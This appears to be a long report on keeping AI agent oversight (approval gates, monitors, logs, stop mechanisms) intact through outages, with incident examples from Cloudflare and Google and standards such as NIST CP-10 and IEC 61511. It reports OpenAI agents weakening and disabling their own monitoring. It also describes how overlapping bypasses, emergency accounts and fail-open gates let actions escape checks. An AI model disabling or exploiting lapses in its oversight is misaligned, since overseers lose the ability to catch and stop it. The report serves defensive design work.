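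Review should start with new access keys, changes to permissions, newly started agents and changes to the oversight infrastructure itself, because the harm from these can still grow. An access key that an agent created during the outage may still be in use, while an email it sent does roughly the same damage whether a reviewer finds it now or in an hour. A simple program can pick out the urgent entries from the log before the slower monitor begins.

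### A safe order of restoration

How the parts depend on each other suggests an order for restoring them. The stop mechanism should have kept working throughout the outage, and if it hasn't, it is the first part to restore.

| Restore | Reason for doing it at this point | Check before continuing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identity and policy | Every later part relies on them to decide who may do what | The policy is the latest approved version and includes withdrawals made during the outage |
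| 2. Recording | The log then covers the rest of the restoration, and monitors have something to read | Test entries from every path reach storage |
| 3. Monitors | They can review the gates' first decisions and start on the backlog | Test events raise alerts that reach a person |
| 4. Gates | Somebody can now detect a gate that allows too much | Each gate refuses a forbidden test action and allows a permitted one |
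| 5. Agents, at low volume | All the checks are in place, and a remaining fault affects few actions | Every action has a log entry and a verdict, and queues stay short |

In Gao and colleagues' general model of crash recovery, a single machine follows a similar sequence. It recovers its own data, synchronises with the other machines and resumes monitoring and reporting before it serves users.

Real systems may not allow quite this order. The identity service may not work without a log. HashiCorp's Vault, for example, rejects requests when none of its log destinations can record them. Engineers can give the service a temporary log on its own machine and merge that into the main log later. The best way to find such circular dependencies is to restart everything from nothing in a test environment, because they don't appear when engineers restart one part at a time.

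Operators should bring agents back in steps, perhaps 5%, 25%, 50% and then all of them, with a pause after each. In the frozen gate example, overload can sustain itself only above 4,000 new requests a second, or 40% of normal traffic. If the gate falls behind while traffic is below that level, it recovers without help. Operators should therefore finish any risky repairs before raising traffic above it.

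Restoring services in a careful order makes an outage longer. When power returned to Google's London data halls at 08:20 on 20 October 2026, many storage devices had shut down abruptly and needed to recover. Engineers held back services that would have made the problem worse. After verifying that the systems were healthy and the stored data was intact, they began to readmit traffic at 11:45, almost three and a half hours after power returned, and did so gradually so that backlogs could clear. Google Cloud explains that responders accepted a longer recovery for some customers to prevent data loss. A company restoring its AI agents will be under the same pressure to hurry, but its engineers may find the delay harder to defend because the harm from unmonitored actions is harder to see than lost data.

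### When is recovery complete?

NIST's catalogue of security measures includes one for recovery, CP-10. It requires an organisation to return a system to "a known state" within a period that the organisation chooses. *CP-10 System Recovery and Reconstitution* divides the work into two stages. Recovery restores the organisation's main functions, and reconstitution then returns the system to full operation. An AI developer whose agents are working again but whose monitors are not might have finished the first stage, depending on which functions it counts. (Elsewhere in this account, "recovery" covers both stages.)

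Reconstitution includes switching off temporary arrangements. This matters for oversight because a bypass that helped during the outage is easy to forget. TAMU-CC's *CP-10 Information System Recovery and Reconstitution*, a Texas university's version of the measure, also mentions possibly reauthorising the system and preparing it against future failures.

"A known state" is a weak requirement for a gate or monitor. The midnight snapshot is a known state, even though 62 withdrawals are missing from it. An older wording in Open Security Architecture's *CP-10 Information System Recovery And Reconstitution* requires a "known secure state", which includes secure settings, reinstalled security patches, data from the latest backup known to be secure, and a full test of the system. That would rule out the unpatched monitor, but arguably not the old permissions, since the backup was secure when it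 was made.

CP-10 also has optional extensions. One, which NIST includes in its baseline for high-impact systems, requires the ability to restore components from protected copies within a set time. Another requires organisations to protect the components they use for recovery, but Open Security Architecture doesn't list it under any baseline. Oversight infrastructure should have this protection anyway, because someone who can alter a snapshot can choose which permissions are restored.

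For oversight infrastructure, a better definition is that recovery ends when somebody has shown that each of the six guarantees holds again:

- Coverage: reconciliation finds a verdict for every action since the agents returned.
- A complete record: the log accepts entries from every path, and staff have marked the start and end of any gap.
- Timely alerts: a test event on each path leads to an alert that a person receives within the normal time.
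- Prior approval: every gate refuses a forbidden test action, and no temporary bypass remains.
- The ability to stop: an operator halts a test agent through the ordinary mechanism and through its backup.
- Integrity of policy and permissions: rules, access rights and software versions match the latest approved ones, including changes made during the outage.

The monitor must also have finished reviewing the backlog, or a named person must have accepted in writing that part of it will go unreviewed. A list of running programs is not enough to show that the monitor is working. In 2003, diagnostics run by FirstEnergy's technicians showed a frozen alarm program as running.

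These checks need to pass at full traffic, because a gate that works at 5% may fail at 100%. A full working day would normally include the busiest hours. If a check fails during that day, the agents should go back to a lower volume while engineers investigate.

CP-10 lets the organisation set the deadline for recovery. If the deadline counts as met when the agents are working again, staff can meet it by leaving the monitors until last. It should count as met only when the last guarantee has passed its check. A developer can set a separate, earlier target for getting the agents back to work, as long as nobody loses a bonus for missing it.

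## Who may switch oversight off in an emergency, and how is it switched back on?

Engineers sometimes can't begin a repair without a temporary bypass, and recovery isn't complete until they remove it. A bypass is the deliberate suspension of a check by a setting, a flag or a person. Suppose every change to a company's servers needs approval from a gate, and a bug makes the gate block everything. Engineers may write a fix within minutes, but the gate blocks that too, because installing the fix changes the servers.

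Three kinds of power can break such a deadlock:

- Emergency access, also called break-glass access, consists of powerful credentials that people keep for times when normal access is down.
- A flag can disable a check, as Google's off switch did for its quota checks in June 2025.
- A direct change to policy edits the rules in force without the usual review, for example to remove a malformed entry that crashes every gate.

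Cloudflare's staff lacked good emergency access during two large outages in late 2025, which lasted about two hours and ten minutes on 18 November and about 25 minutes on 5 December. Both times, the company's own security systems kept staff from the tools they needed for the repair, according to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025). In November many customers were locked out too, because the login page relied on Turnstile, Cloudflare's test for telling people from bots, which was down. The same dependency had blocked password logins in an outage that June, as Cloudflare (2025) reported at the time.

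These powers would also be very useful to someone trying to escape oversight. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Identity and access management* (2026), part of the Australian government's security manual, warns that nobody can directly trace actions taken with an emergency account to an individual, and that the system may not log them. Staff use such accounts so rarely that they have little sense of what normal use is. In an emergency they are also likely to be tired, hurried and expecting strange behaviour, which makes misuse easier to miss. Anyone able to cause an outage might also get staff to switch off a check.

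### How process plants bypass a safety system

Operators of oil platforms, refineries and chemical plants have decades of experience with this problem. Their safety systems shut a process down automatically when, for example, the pressure in a vessel rises too high, and technicians have to bypass parts of these systems for maintenance or start-up. Under IEC 61511, the international standard for these systems, a plant's specification describes how staff will control and then clear each bypass, according to Instrumentation Tools. Kenexis, a safety consultancy, adds that a bypass needs a time limit and measures to compensate for the missing protection. A guide for inspectors of offshore platforms from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, covers who may authorise a bypass, how long it may last and who must know about it.

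Each practice suggests a rule for AI oversight:

| Practice in a process plant | Rule for AI oversight |
|---|---|
| Written reason: a permit or log explains the bypass | A bypass starts only after someone has entered its reason, scope and owner in a separate record that the bypass cannot switch off |
| Authorisation: safety-critical equipment needs approval at a higher level | Two people approve, at least one of them from outside the team doing the repair |
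| Risk assessment: staff consider the bypass together with any others in force | The approvers see every active bypass and which checks remain |
| Substitute protection: something else covers the hazard | Agents pause, lose their riskier permissions or need a person's approval for each risky action |
| Time limit: a longer bypass needs further assessment and approval | The bypass expires by default, within one working shift |
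| Visible indication: control room operators know about every bypass | Alert screens show which checks are off, and each shift tells the next |
| Confirmed return to service: staff make sure the protection works again | The bypass stays on the list until a test event passes and someone has reviewed the actions taken in the meantime |

The risk assessment should start by checking whether the gate is actually wrong. If it suddenly refuses hundreds of commands, it may be faulty, or an agent may be issuing that many dangerous commands. Reading a few of the refused commands takes a minute or two and could prevent someone from switching off a gate that is working correctly.

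Bypasses that look acceptable separately can be dangerous together. Suppose a gate catches 90% of dangerous actions and a reviewing monitor independently catches 90% of the rest, so 1% escape both. With the gate off, 10% escape. One engineer may accept that for an hour because the monitor is still running, while another turns the monitor off for an hour because they assume the gate is running. While the two bypasses overlap, every dangerous action escapes. A shared list of active bypasses would prevent this if approvers were required to check it.

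The risk of a bypass also depends on where it takes effect. HSE distinguishes between overriding one sensor and overriding the output, such as the valve that closes when any of several sensors detects a problem. Output overrides need special attention because they can defeat all those sensors at once. Similarly, if engineers bypass one faulty monitor in an AI oversight system, the others can still trigger a block, but if they disable the software that does the blocking, none of the monitors can. Engineers should therefore bypass the smallest part that lets them do the repair.

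For the same reason, one flag should never disable both blocking and logging, as Anthropic's did for eleven months. Cloudflare's firewall, which filters traffic to customers' websites, has separate rule actions for blocking a request, logging it and skipping further checks. A gate for AI agents could have a similar choice. If the gate works but refuses too much, operators could switch it from blocking to logging, and it would still record what it would have refused. If the gate keeps crashing, a separate recorder has to save the agents' actions for later review.

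### Making a bypass end

HSE lists overrides of an emergency shutdown system that last longer than one shift among the things that should concern an inspector. Workers on later shifts may not know why the override is there, or may assume it is normal. HSE therefore asks for shift handovers to cover overrides, and recommends passing on important information both in writing and in conversation.

Automatic expiry limits how long checks stay off when staff forget to end a bypass. Suppose staff forget to end two bypasses a year and a quarterly audit finds each one, on average, 45 days later. The checks are then off for about 90 days in total. If every bypass expires after eight hours, the total is at most 16 hours.

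Each gate should store the expiry time with the bypass and enforce it locally. If a central controller has to send a message to end the bypass, the bypass may continue for as long as the controller is down. Staff should get a warning perhaps half an hour before expiry, because a check that comes back in the middle of a repair could block the repair again. They can then ask for an extension, which should need more senior approval than the original bypass, because staff may otherwise keep renewing it every eight hours indefinitely.

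A check may still be broken when its bypass expires. Automation Forum's *IEC 61511 Safety Bypass and Override* treats expiry and the return to service as separate steps, and AI developers should too. Before the agents resume, developers should test that the gate refuses a forbidden action, as they should after an outage.

The period without the check also needs a review. After Cloudflare's November outage, during which some organisations worked around its protections, Krebs on Security (2025) published a list of questions for them to ask. These included what they had bypassed and for how long, who approved emergency changes, whether anyone had set up new services "just for now", and whether there was a plan to undo it all. Temporary services are easy to overlook because removing the bypass doesn't remove them, nor does it remove any keys or further agents that an AI agent created while the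 check was off.

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, did more than run a single test event before restoring access to an internal model. According to IT Brief New Zealand, it had halted access after the model behaved in unwanted ways during a limited internal rollout, and it rebuilt parts of its monitoring before redeploying the model on a restricted basis. Webull's *OpenAI Warns Autonomous AI Agents Could Learn To Bypass Safeguards* reports that OpenAI first replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved and found that the new safeguards detected significantly more of the misaligned actions. Replays are realistic tests because the behaviour really happened. But OpenAI had also used those failures to design its improvements, so good results on them are weaker evidence that the safeguards would detect other kinds of failure.

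### Emergency accounts

The Australian manual allows emergency accounts to be used only when normal login methods don't work, and only for specific authorised activities. Because the accounts are not tied to a person, organisations should write down who used one, why, and what they did. Each account has a custodian, who should be the only one to know its password or key. If anyone else uses the account, the custodian changes the credentials and tests the account again. The manual also requires central logging of every use.

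Microsoft gives similar but more detailed practical advice for Entra, its login service. An organisation should have at least two emergency accounts that use a different login method from the one administrators normally use, and should keep the credentials in fireproof safes in separate places. Every use should trigger an alert, and a team should then preserve the logs and determine whether the account was used for a drill, a real emergency or misuse.

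Microsoft also advises exempting these accounts from rules that block or restrict logins, since such rules could lock people out during an emergency. Routine clean-up can do the same. The Australian manual has a general rule that disables privileged access after 45 days of inactivity, but an emergency account may go unused for years. Microsoft says the credentials for emergency accounts must not expire or be subject to automated clean-up. These accounts therefore have the highest privileges and fewer automatic protections than ordinary accounts, which makes the alert on every use especially important.

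That alert may fail during an outage. Microsoft's example searches login records in Azure Monitor, and Microsoft's loss of security logs in September 2024 affected both Entra's logs and Azure Monitor. An alarm on the safe would be a useful second signal, because it would alert staff that someone had taken the key even if no login record arrived.

The two sets of guidance differ most on testing. The Australian manual requires a test when an organisation first sets up emergency access, after each change of credentials and after every fundamental change to its infrastructure. Microsoft requires one at least every 90 days, and after relevant staff changes. Its drills include logging in, performing an administrative task, updating the list of authorised people and confirming that the alerts work. Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* warns that an organisation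 without such tests may discover in a crisis that its credentials have expired or its accounts are disabled.

Microsoft's schedule is better for AI oversight. If an account breaks at random about once every two years and staff test it every 90 days, then about 6% of the time it will be broken without anyone knowing. With two accounts that fail independently, both will be broken about 0.5% of the time. Under the Australian minimum, a company that didn't change its infrastructure or credentials for two years could go that long without a test, and its account would more likely than not be broken by the end.

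Giving more people emergency access speeds up the response to an outage but weakens security. Before its outages, Cloudflare let only a few people use its emergency routes, and they could reach only some of the tools. It has since built backup routes for 18 important services and opened them to more people. More than 200 staff practised using these routes on 7 April 2026.

More people with emergency access means more credentials to steal, but requiring two people to act together can more than make up for this. Suppose each authorised person has a 50% chance of being reachable at three in the morning, and a 1% chance each year of having their credentials stolen. If these chances are independent:

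| Who can use emergency access | Chance that enough people are reachable | Chance that thieves get enough credentials in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of 4 people | 94% | 3.9% |
| Any two of 4 people | 69% | 0.06% |
| Any two of 10 people | 99% | 0.4% |

Requiring approval from any two of ten authorised people is harder for an attacker to abuse than requiring it from any one of four, and it is also more likely that enough people can be reached. The advantage is probably smaller in practice, since one phishing campaign can catch several colleagues and a public holiday can make half the team unreachable. Even so, a company with only four authorised people that starts requiring a second approval may find the delays so annoying that it drops the rule, when it would have been better to authorise more people.

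Someone also has to decide who may suspend a check. Tenable's *1.1.2 Ensure two emergency access accounts have been defined*, a configuration rule for Microsoft's systems, requires senior management to authorise and distribute the procedures for these accounts. Senior management at AI developers should do the same with procedures for suspending a check, particularly as the developers' public documents do not name anyone with the authority to pause a deployment.

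### An off switch can cause an outage

On 5 December 2025 Cloudflare's engineers were trying to protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability in React, a popular tool for building websites. Cloudflare (2025) describes how switching off an unneeded test tool caused an outage instead:

1. The firewall could inspect up to 128 KB of each request. Engineers began raising this to 1 MB, using a system that releases changes gradually.
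2. An internal tool for testing new firewall rules did not support the larger size. Customers' traffic did not depend on it, so the engineers decided to turn it off.
3. They used an off switch designed to disable misbehaving rules quickly. It relied on a different system, which sends changes to the whole network within seconds.
4. The switch correctly skipped the test rules. A later part of the software then tried to read the results of those rules, which did not exist, and failed.
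5. Affected websites returned errors for virtually every request.

The change went out at 08:47 UTC and reached the whole network within a minute. Automatic alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident at 08:50. Engineers began reversing the change at 09:11, and all traffic was back to normal by 09:12. The change affected customers who used both an older version of Cloudflare's software and a standard set of firewall rules. They accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's HTTP (web) traffic.

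The engineers had followed the standard procedure, and the switch had worked several times before. But nobody had used it on this type of rule, which runs a second set of rules, and the bug had gone undetected for many years. The switch's past successes on other types were poor evidence that it would work on this one. Operators of an AI gate should test its off switch on every type of rule it can disable, and repeat the tests when the gate's software changes.

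A faulty off switch in an AI gate could block every action, which people would notice quickly, but it could also disable more rules than intended without anyone noticing. After switching off one rule, operators should therefore send test events to confirm that the neighbouring rules still work.

Trying a bypass on a small part of the network first would also help. Cloudflare's alerts took about three minutes to expose the fault. If the company had first changed 1% of its network and waited that long, the fault would have affected only about 0.3% of its traffic, though a problem that small might have taken longer to trigger an alert. Cloudflare has since built a system for gradually releasing configuration changes, including flags like the one in December. A few minutes' delay is usually worth it for a bypass, but a command to halt a dangerous agent should still go everywhere at once.

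### May an AI agent repair its own oversight?

An engineer whose monitor breaks at night may well ask an AI agent to fix it. The agent can read the logs and write a patch faster than most people, and a quick repair means fewer unmonitored actions. But if the monitor also covers that agent, it is changing the system meant to catch its own mistakes.

Oversight can be weakened without an attacker or an unusual task. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened parts of its internal monitoring during routine engineering work, according to CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the company is trying to make monitoring harder for models to disable.

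Any change to monitoring should need approval from outside the monitored task. The agent may diagnose the fault, propose a fix and test it on a copy, but it should not be able to approve or install the fix. The user who assigned the task should not approve the fix either, since that person wants the task finished and may not realise that the fix affects monitoring. A second agent that works from the first one's instructions and summary is not really outside the task. The approver should be someone responsible for oversight, and should read the change itself instead of the agent's description.

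HSE's *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low / undefined safety integrity* sets out a similar principle for process plants. It calls for the systems that control a process to be independent of those that keep it safe, wherever reasonably practicable. It also calls for control over who can access software functions.

Recent official guidance on AI supports parts of the rule, though none of it is specifically about repairing oversight. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Information security manual September 2026 changes* (2026) recommends human approval before an AI application takes sensitive or high-impact actions. The earlier version recommended that applications flag actions for human approval if the organisation had defined them as risky. The 2026 document also recommends that material an agent retrieves from outside never be able to change security policies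 or approval requirements, and that an agent's tools have only the permissions that both the user and the agent's task allow. Under the last recommendation, an engineer who starts an agent from an emergency account would not automatically pass on the account's powers.

The same document recommends that organisations keep logs of outside service providers' access that the providers cannot modify or delete. An agent's access when it repairs monitoring should be logged the same way, because otherwise the record of the repair may depend on the system being repaired.

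The rule covers only what the company lists as part of monitoring. The list should include the monitor's own code, the software that sends actions to the monitor, the alert settings and the recorder. Keeping these files in a separate place with their own permissions makes the rule easier to enforce, because an ordinary coding task then cannot change them. Reconciliation can help find anything missing from the list.

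### What the delay costs

Outside approval makes some repairs slower. If agents propose 40 changes to monitoring a week and each takes 15 minutes to review, the reviews take ten hours a week, which a large AI developer can easily staff. If they propose 400, the developer needs two or three full-time reviewers, who may tire and start approving everything, much as users of Claude Code approve nearly everything. It is better to reduce the number of tasks that touch monitoring than to hurry the reviews.

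Waiting ten minutes for an approver would have made Cloudflare's 25-minute December outage 40% longer. However, Cloudflare fixed the problem by reversing a recent change. A company can approve such reversals in advance, as long as they return the system to a previously approved version and do not restore any permission that administrators have since withdrawn. Many of the most urgent repairs would then not have to wait for approval.

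For other repairs, the harm from a delay depends on which part is broken. If it is a reviewing monitor, a ten-minute delay mostly means later alerts. A broken recorder may be losing evidence every second once its buffer is full, so the approver should handle its repairs first. If a gate is broken, the company can pause the agents that depend on it. Pausing 200 agents for ten minutes loses about 33 agent-hours of work, which is a modest loss unless customers are relying on those agents at the time.

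If no approver answers, one authorised person could repair the gate alone, provided the affected agents stay paused, an alert goes to everyone on the approval list, and a second person checks the change before the agents resume. An engineer can then fix the gate overnight, but the agents may have to wait until a second person is available.

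## Which guarantees should fail closed?

Keeping agents paused until somebody approves a repair is one way of failing closed. Engineers disagree about how widely to apply that policy. Security specialists tend to want a broken check to block every request, while reliability engineers often prefer to let requests through, because blocking them all can turn a small fault into a large outage.

### Refuse by default, or keep serving?

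Since the 1970s, security designers have taught the principle of fail-safe defaults, under which nobody has access unless a rule grants it. One reason is that people complain when they are wrongly refused access, but access granted by mistake can go unnoticed for a long time.

NIST's catalogue of security measures includes a similar principle, continuous protection, which calls for data to stay protected at all times, including during failures, interruptions and shutdowns. A gate that fails open leaves data unprotected during the failure.

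NIST's specific measures for failures are less strict. One requires a system to fail into a known state, but the organisation chooses the state, according to Open Security Architecture's *SC-24 Fail in Known State*. Another requires fail-safe procedures, and the examples in Open Security Architecture's *SI-17 Fail-safe Procedures* range from shutting down processes to doing nothing. An organisation could probably satisfy both with a gate that fails open, if it chose that behaviour in advance. The older wording of *CP-12 Safe Mode* describes a restricted way of operating for systems such as nuclear power plants and air traffic control. This is the most useful of the three measures for AI oversight, because it allows for something between full operation and a halt.

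After its June 2025 outage, Google, by contrast, promised to separate the functions of Service Control, the system that had crashed, and make them fail open, according to the report that Ventrata reproduced. This is sensible for quota checks, since Google can bill heavy users or slow them down afterwards.

But the same system also checks whether each request is authorised, and Google worded its promise broadly enough to cover those checks too. If an authorisation check failed open, strangers might read a customer's private data, and Google could not undo the disclosure. Google presumably doesn't intend this. Approvals for irreversible acts, such as deleting the only copy of a database, belong in the same category as authorisation. If a quota or approval check wrongly refuses a request, somebody has to wait. Wrongly allowing a request that exceeds a quota does small, mostly recoverable damage,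 but allowing an act without the required approval may do permanent damage.

### Cloudflare's two policies

Cloudflare has designed some products to fail closed and others to fail open. On 12 June 2025, the day of Google's outage, an outside cloud provider that stored data for Cloudflare's Workers KV went down, and about 90% of requests to Workers KV failed. Many Cloudflare products read their settings from this store. Cloudflare had moved it to a single outside provider earlier that year. The company's *Redesigning Workers KV for increased availability and faster performance* (2025) explains that it knew this was riskier but regarded it as a temporary step while it built its own storage.

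Two products failed closed by design. Access, which controls logins to a company's internal applications, could not look up policies or identities, so it refused every login that depended on a person's identity. Gateway, which filters employees' internet traffic, stopped passing traffic through its proxy so that nothing could bypass customers' rules. The disruption lasted almost two and a half hours.

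Access failed closed for people, but Cloudflare reported that programs using service tokens or certificates to log in were unaffected. AI agents often use such credentials, so in a similar outage at an AI developer, they could keep working while the staff who supervise them were locked out.

Access also stopped saving command logs for some sessions that were already open. Those sessions apparently continued, so the same product failed closed for new logins but open for logging. WARP, the program that connects staff computers to Cloudflare, has an emergency override for disconnecting them, but it was also unavailable because it relied on Workers KV.

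Seventy-seven minutes into the outage, Gateway's engineers began changing its rules to work without identity data, so customers waited while the engineers designed a reduced mode. If they had built and tested one beforehand, switching to it might have taken only a few minutes.

Cloudflare had the opposite kind of outage in November 2025, when its bot detector, which estimates whether a website visitor is a person or a program, received a file it could not read and customers' sites went down with it. After that outage and another in December, Cloudflare made a "Fail Small" plan that included a review of how each critical product fails. In the original plan, Cloudflare concluded that a broken bot detector should let visitors through with a reasonable default classification.

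By spring 2026 Cloudflare had adopted a general order of preference for how its products fail. A product first fails static, using its last good configuration (Cloudflare calls this "fail stale"). If it has none, it fails open or closed depending on whether reduced service is better than no service. The bot detector fails open in that case. Trying the saved configuration first is a good rule for AI gates too, as long as the copy is recent.

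The two policies are consistent because a bot detector sorts visitors to sites that are already public, while Access protects applications that are supposed to be private. But Cloudflare's test for choosing between them leaves out attackers. Reduced service may be acceptable to ordinary visitors and also help someone running thousands of bots.

### What failing open costs

A rough calculation helps with the choice. If a gate fails open, the expected extra loss is:

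extra loss = hours down × actions per hour × harmful share × share the check would stop × damage per harmful action

Suppose a gate is down for 10 hours while agents take 2,000 actions an hour. One action in a million is harmful, the gate would have stopped 80% of the harmful ones, and each does $5 million of damage:

10 × 2,000 × 0.000001 × 0.8 × $5,000,000 = $80,000

If halting the agents costs $5,000 an hour, failing closed costs $50,000 and is the better choice. If each harmful action does only $5,000 of damage, failing open adds $80 in losses, so halting the agents would waste money.

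The length of the outage doesn't affect this comparison, because both costs grow in proportion to it. With these figures, failing closed is cheaper whenever a harmful action does more than about $3.1 million of damage. In practice, the hourly cost of halting tends to rise as an outage continues. Agents can catch up after a ten-minute pause, but customers may leave after a day. A company that fails closed therefore needs a reduced mode ready for long outages.

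The damage figure should include only what staff can't undo. If a colleague can restore a deleted branch the next morning, the damage is perhaps an hour's work, however valuable the code was.

Failing closed also costs less when it applies only to dangerous actions. Suppose only 20 of the 2,000 hourly actions could do serious damage, and holding those 20 costs $500 an hour because other work has to wait for them. Over ten hours, this costs $5,000 and avoids the whole $80,000 loss, while halting every agent would cost $50,000 to avoid the same loss.

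The least reliable number is the harmful share. To show with 95% confidence that it is below one in a million, staff would have to examine about three million actions and find none harmful. At 2,000 an hour, agents would take two months to produce that many. The expected loss is $800,000 if the true share is one in 100,000 and $8,000 if it is one in ten million. A company could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, so the formula is better for ruling out bad choices than for deciding close ones.

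Averages can also mislead, because the $80,000 represents roughly a 1.6% chance of losing $5 million. A company that could not survive that loss should halt its agents even when the average slightly favours letting them continue.

### When an adversary picks the moment

The formula treats harmful actions as accidents that happen at a steady rate, but an adversary can wait for the gate to fail. Suppose there is a 5% chance that an adversary is waiting to take a single action that does $5 million of damage. Failing open then adds an expected loss of $200,000 (0.05 × 0.8 × $5 million). The loss is the same whether the outage lasts ten minutes or ten hours, because one action takes seconds. Halting for ten minutes costs about $830. Even if accidents never happened, failing closed would be cheaper for any outage shorter than 40 hours.

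Small harms can also add up. One $5,000 action by the same adversary adds an expected loss of $200, but an agent that acts every two seconds could repeat it 18,000 times in ten hours, for an expected loss of $3.6 million. If the gate failed open but software elsewhere limited such actions to ten an hour, the expected loss would be $20,000, which is less than the cost of halting. So a check on small, recoverable harms can fail open if something else limits how often they happen.

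Other adversaries may want the work to stop. If a gate fails closed, anyone who can overload it can idle the agents. At $5,000 an hour, ten idle hours a week would cost $2.6 million a year. Repeated halts would also annoy staff, who might eventually switch the gate off. These risks justify giving the gate spare capacity and a well-separated backup, but they don't justify letting it fail open, because the same overload would then let harmful actions through.

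Web browser developers have already debated this question. A website proves its identity with a certificate, which the organisation that issued it can revoke, for example after someone steals the site's secret key. For years, most browsers used a soft-fail check, which queried the issuer about whether a certificate was still valid but accepted the certificate if no reply came.

Browser makers had sensible reasons for letting browsers accept certificates they could not check. Issuers' servers were sometimes slow or down, and the login pages of hotel and airport networks often blocked the check. If browsers had rejected these certificates, a fault at one issuer would have made many websites unreachable, and attackers would have had a reason to cause such faults.

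Soft-fail checks did very little against the attackers they were meant to stop. An attacker generally has to control part of the victim's connection to exploit a stolen certificate, and can usually use that control to block the query to the issuer too. The check could therefore be useless in an attack even if it worked on 99% of ordinary visits.

Improvements to browsers' certificate checks mostly avoided the choice between failing open and failing closed. In 2012 Google dropped most live revocation checks from Chrome and began sending browsers a list of important revocations in advance. An attacker would find it harder to block that list for days than to block a single live check. Under another scheme, the website supplies a recent signed statement that its certificate is valid. Some certificates now expire within days, so a stolen one soon becomes useless. An AI gate can use all three methods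 by receiving revocations in advance, asking for recent proof of approval, and letting permissions expire quickly.

Cloudflare made a more limited compromise in June 2025. Its Turnstile test gives each visitor who passes a token, which the website asks Cloudflare to confirm. When these confirmations began to fail, Cloudflare used off switches to skip some of the steps behind them, so that visitors could continue. Bots still had to pass the test to get a token. But while the switches were on, a token could work more than once, which Cloudflare acknowledged might have allowed some attacks. Giving up one property of a check is often better than giving up the whole check, but it matters which one. If an AI gate lost track of which approvals had been used, an agent with approval to delete one file might reuse it to delete a hundred.

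### A default for each function

A gate can do more than allow or refuse an action. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), a proposed framework for judging whether companies' agents are ready for use, adds the options of holding an action, narrowing it, passing it to a person and quarantining its result. In one of its examples, a finance agent may prepare a $75,000 payment but must not send the instruction until the payment has the required approval. If the approval system is down, the agent can still do most of its work.

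The table applies these arguments to six functions of oversight infrastructure. The time limits are starting points for a company whose agents mostly write and run software, and each company should replace them with figures based on its own costs.

| Function that is down | Default | Time limit | Reduced mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of irreversible actions | Fail closed | None: the action waits until a gate or an authorised person answers | Agents prepare actions without carrying them out; two people approve urgent ones |
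| Permission changes | Fail static for existing permissions, fail closed for new ones | 15 minutes for risky permissions, 6 hours for reading ordinary files | Agents read and test but do not deploy; withdrawals travel by a second route |
| Logging | Hold entries in a buffer, then fail closed | Until the buffer is 80% full | The recorder shortens its entries; only low-risk reading continues once the limit passes |
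| Review after the fact | Fail open while the record is intact | 20 hours, or less if damage becomes permanent sooner | Fewer agents run; a backup monitor reads the riskiest entries |
| Alerts | Fail open while a second channel works | 15 minutes once no channel works | A person reads the monitor's verdicts directly |
| Stop mechanism | Fail closed: agents that lose contact with it halt themselves | 5 minutes, or 30 seconds for agents with dangerous access | Staff revoke keys or cut the network connection |

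**Approval of irreversible actions.** This row has no time limit because an irreversible action does not become safer as an outage continues. The company has to decide in advance which actions are irreversible, and any action it has not classified should count as irreversible too. An agent should not make this judgement about its own actions, particularly during an outage, when calling an action reversible would be the quickest way to finish a task.

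**Permission changes.** A gate with a saved copy of permissions can keep checking them when it loses its outside connection. NIST recommends this kind of self-reliance because a system that needs an outside connection to remain trustworthy is vulnerable to losing it. But if 100 permissions are withdrawn a day, a 15-minute-old copy will miss about one withdrawal on average, and a six-hour-old copy will miss 25. Missing 25 may be acceptable for reading ordinary files, but it is too many for deploying code.

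**Logging.** AU-5, NIST's control for logging failures, leaves the response largely to the organisation, so the company has to set its own limit for stopping agents. Stopping them when log storage is 80% full leaves room to record the halt and any actions that agents must finish safely. If entries are arriving unusually fast, the company should stop agents earlier.

**Review after the fact.** The 20-hour limit assumes that staff can restore deleted files for 24 hours and need four hours to investigate an alert. If the monitor returns after 20 hours and reviews the oldest entries first, staff have just enough time to undo the earliest damage. A company that keeps deleted files for a week could set a longer limit.

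When alerts fail, the monitor may still be classifying actions correctly, and someone can read its list of verdicts directly. This is tedious but workable for a night. If nobody can reach the list either, nobody can act on the monitor's findings until the alert channel returns, so agents with risky permissions should pause.

**Stop mechanism.** Unlike a gate, the stop mechanism is not something agents normally ask for approval, so it can fail closed only if they need its continued permission to run. The short-lived permits suggested for restarting agents after an outage could be used for this at all times, if the stop mechanism had to renew them every five minutes. Software outside the agent should enforce the expiry so that the agent cannot ignore it. With 200 agents that each act every two seconds, five-minute permits allow 30,000 actions after staff lose control, and 30-second permits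 allow 3,000. As with leases, shorter permits make the system more sensitive to brief network faults.

Each default assumes that the other functions are working. If logging and review fail together, review can no longer fail open, because there will be no logs to review later. If the stop mechanism and alerts are both down, an agent could do something alarming and nobody would be alerted or able to stop it. A company should therefore also list the combinations of failures that should halt all agents, even if each failure looks minor by itself.

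### When halting is dangerous

Halting an agent may do more harm than leaving a task unfinished. For example, a robot arm that freezes while pressing on someone may keep pressing.

Two papers on AI-directed robots address this problem, and both use failing closed as the default. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) proposes a gate that checks each action against a mission digitally signed by an operator. The gate refuses ordinary actions if the mission has expired, the robot's information is out of date or the gate's own software returns an error. A small set of emergency actions can be approved in advance, under a separate policy that allows them only in narrowly defined situations. These actions include stopping movement, releasing a dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position and calling a person.

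The paper also warns against letting the robot's controller carry out the language model's commands directly if the gate crashes. The gate should be a required part of the path to the motors, so that commands cannot reach them without it. In trials with two language models, the gate rejected all 109 unauthorised actions that the models proposed. This is encouraging, but the result comes from a working gate and doesn't show what happens when one crashes.

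*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader system that approves a robot's actions, watches them as they happen and handles recovery. This system also fails closed if it crashes, but the paper concedes that this may itself cause failures in time-critical work. The paper suggests leaving safety to the robot's low-level controller or hardware for reflexes that must happen within a thousandth of a second, such as avoiding a collision.

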